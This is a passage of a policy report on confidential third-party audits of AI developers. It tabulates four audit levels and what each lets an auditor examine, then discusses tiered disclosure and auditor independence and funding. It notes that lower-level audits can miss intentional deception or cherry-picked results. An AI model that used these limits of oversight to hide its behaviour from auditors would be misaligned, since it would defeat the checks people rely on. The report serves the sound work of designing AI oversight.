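Confidential auditing would let an expert check the secret parts. Brundage and colleagues designed their four levels for audits of AI developers. The last column gives their January 2026 forecast of when each level would be feasible.

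| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through the developer's interface, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs, some model internals, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
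| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data, safety-related messages and any process the auditor chooses | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 |

At the first level, the auditor largely takes the company's statements on trust. At the second, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and can detect cherry-picked results, which a buyer can't do from a system card. Below the third level, the auditor could still miss intentional deception.

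A ranking publisher is much simpler to audit than an AI developer. An auditor could read the private questions, regrade a random sample of answers, confirm that the filters were on or off as stated, and check that the publisher hadn't left out any results. The auditor's published finding might be a single page. Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies also allowed for an independent audit.

Audits also fit a system of tiered disclosure. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests one level of detail for the public, more for trusted bodies such as governments, and the most for the developer, which needs to know about a vulnerability to fix it. An insurer or a large buyer could join the middle tier under a confidentiality agreement. U.S. federal buyers already have two tiers under memorandum M-26-04, but neither gives them the full method behind a safety score.

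The main difficulty is keeping auditors independent of the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend disclosure of financial ties, limits on moving between audit and industry jobs, and a body that audits the auditors. Some of these researchers work for organisations, including AIUC, that could gain from more auditing. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

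Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, so that no assessor depends on the company it is assessing. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* sensibly adds that no single funder should be essential to an assessor's survival and that AI companies should have no seats on its board. The companies could still pressure assessors by threatening to leave the fund after a bad report, so they would have to commit their money several years in advance.
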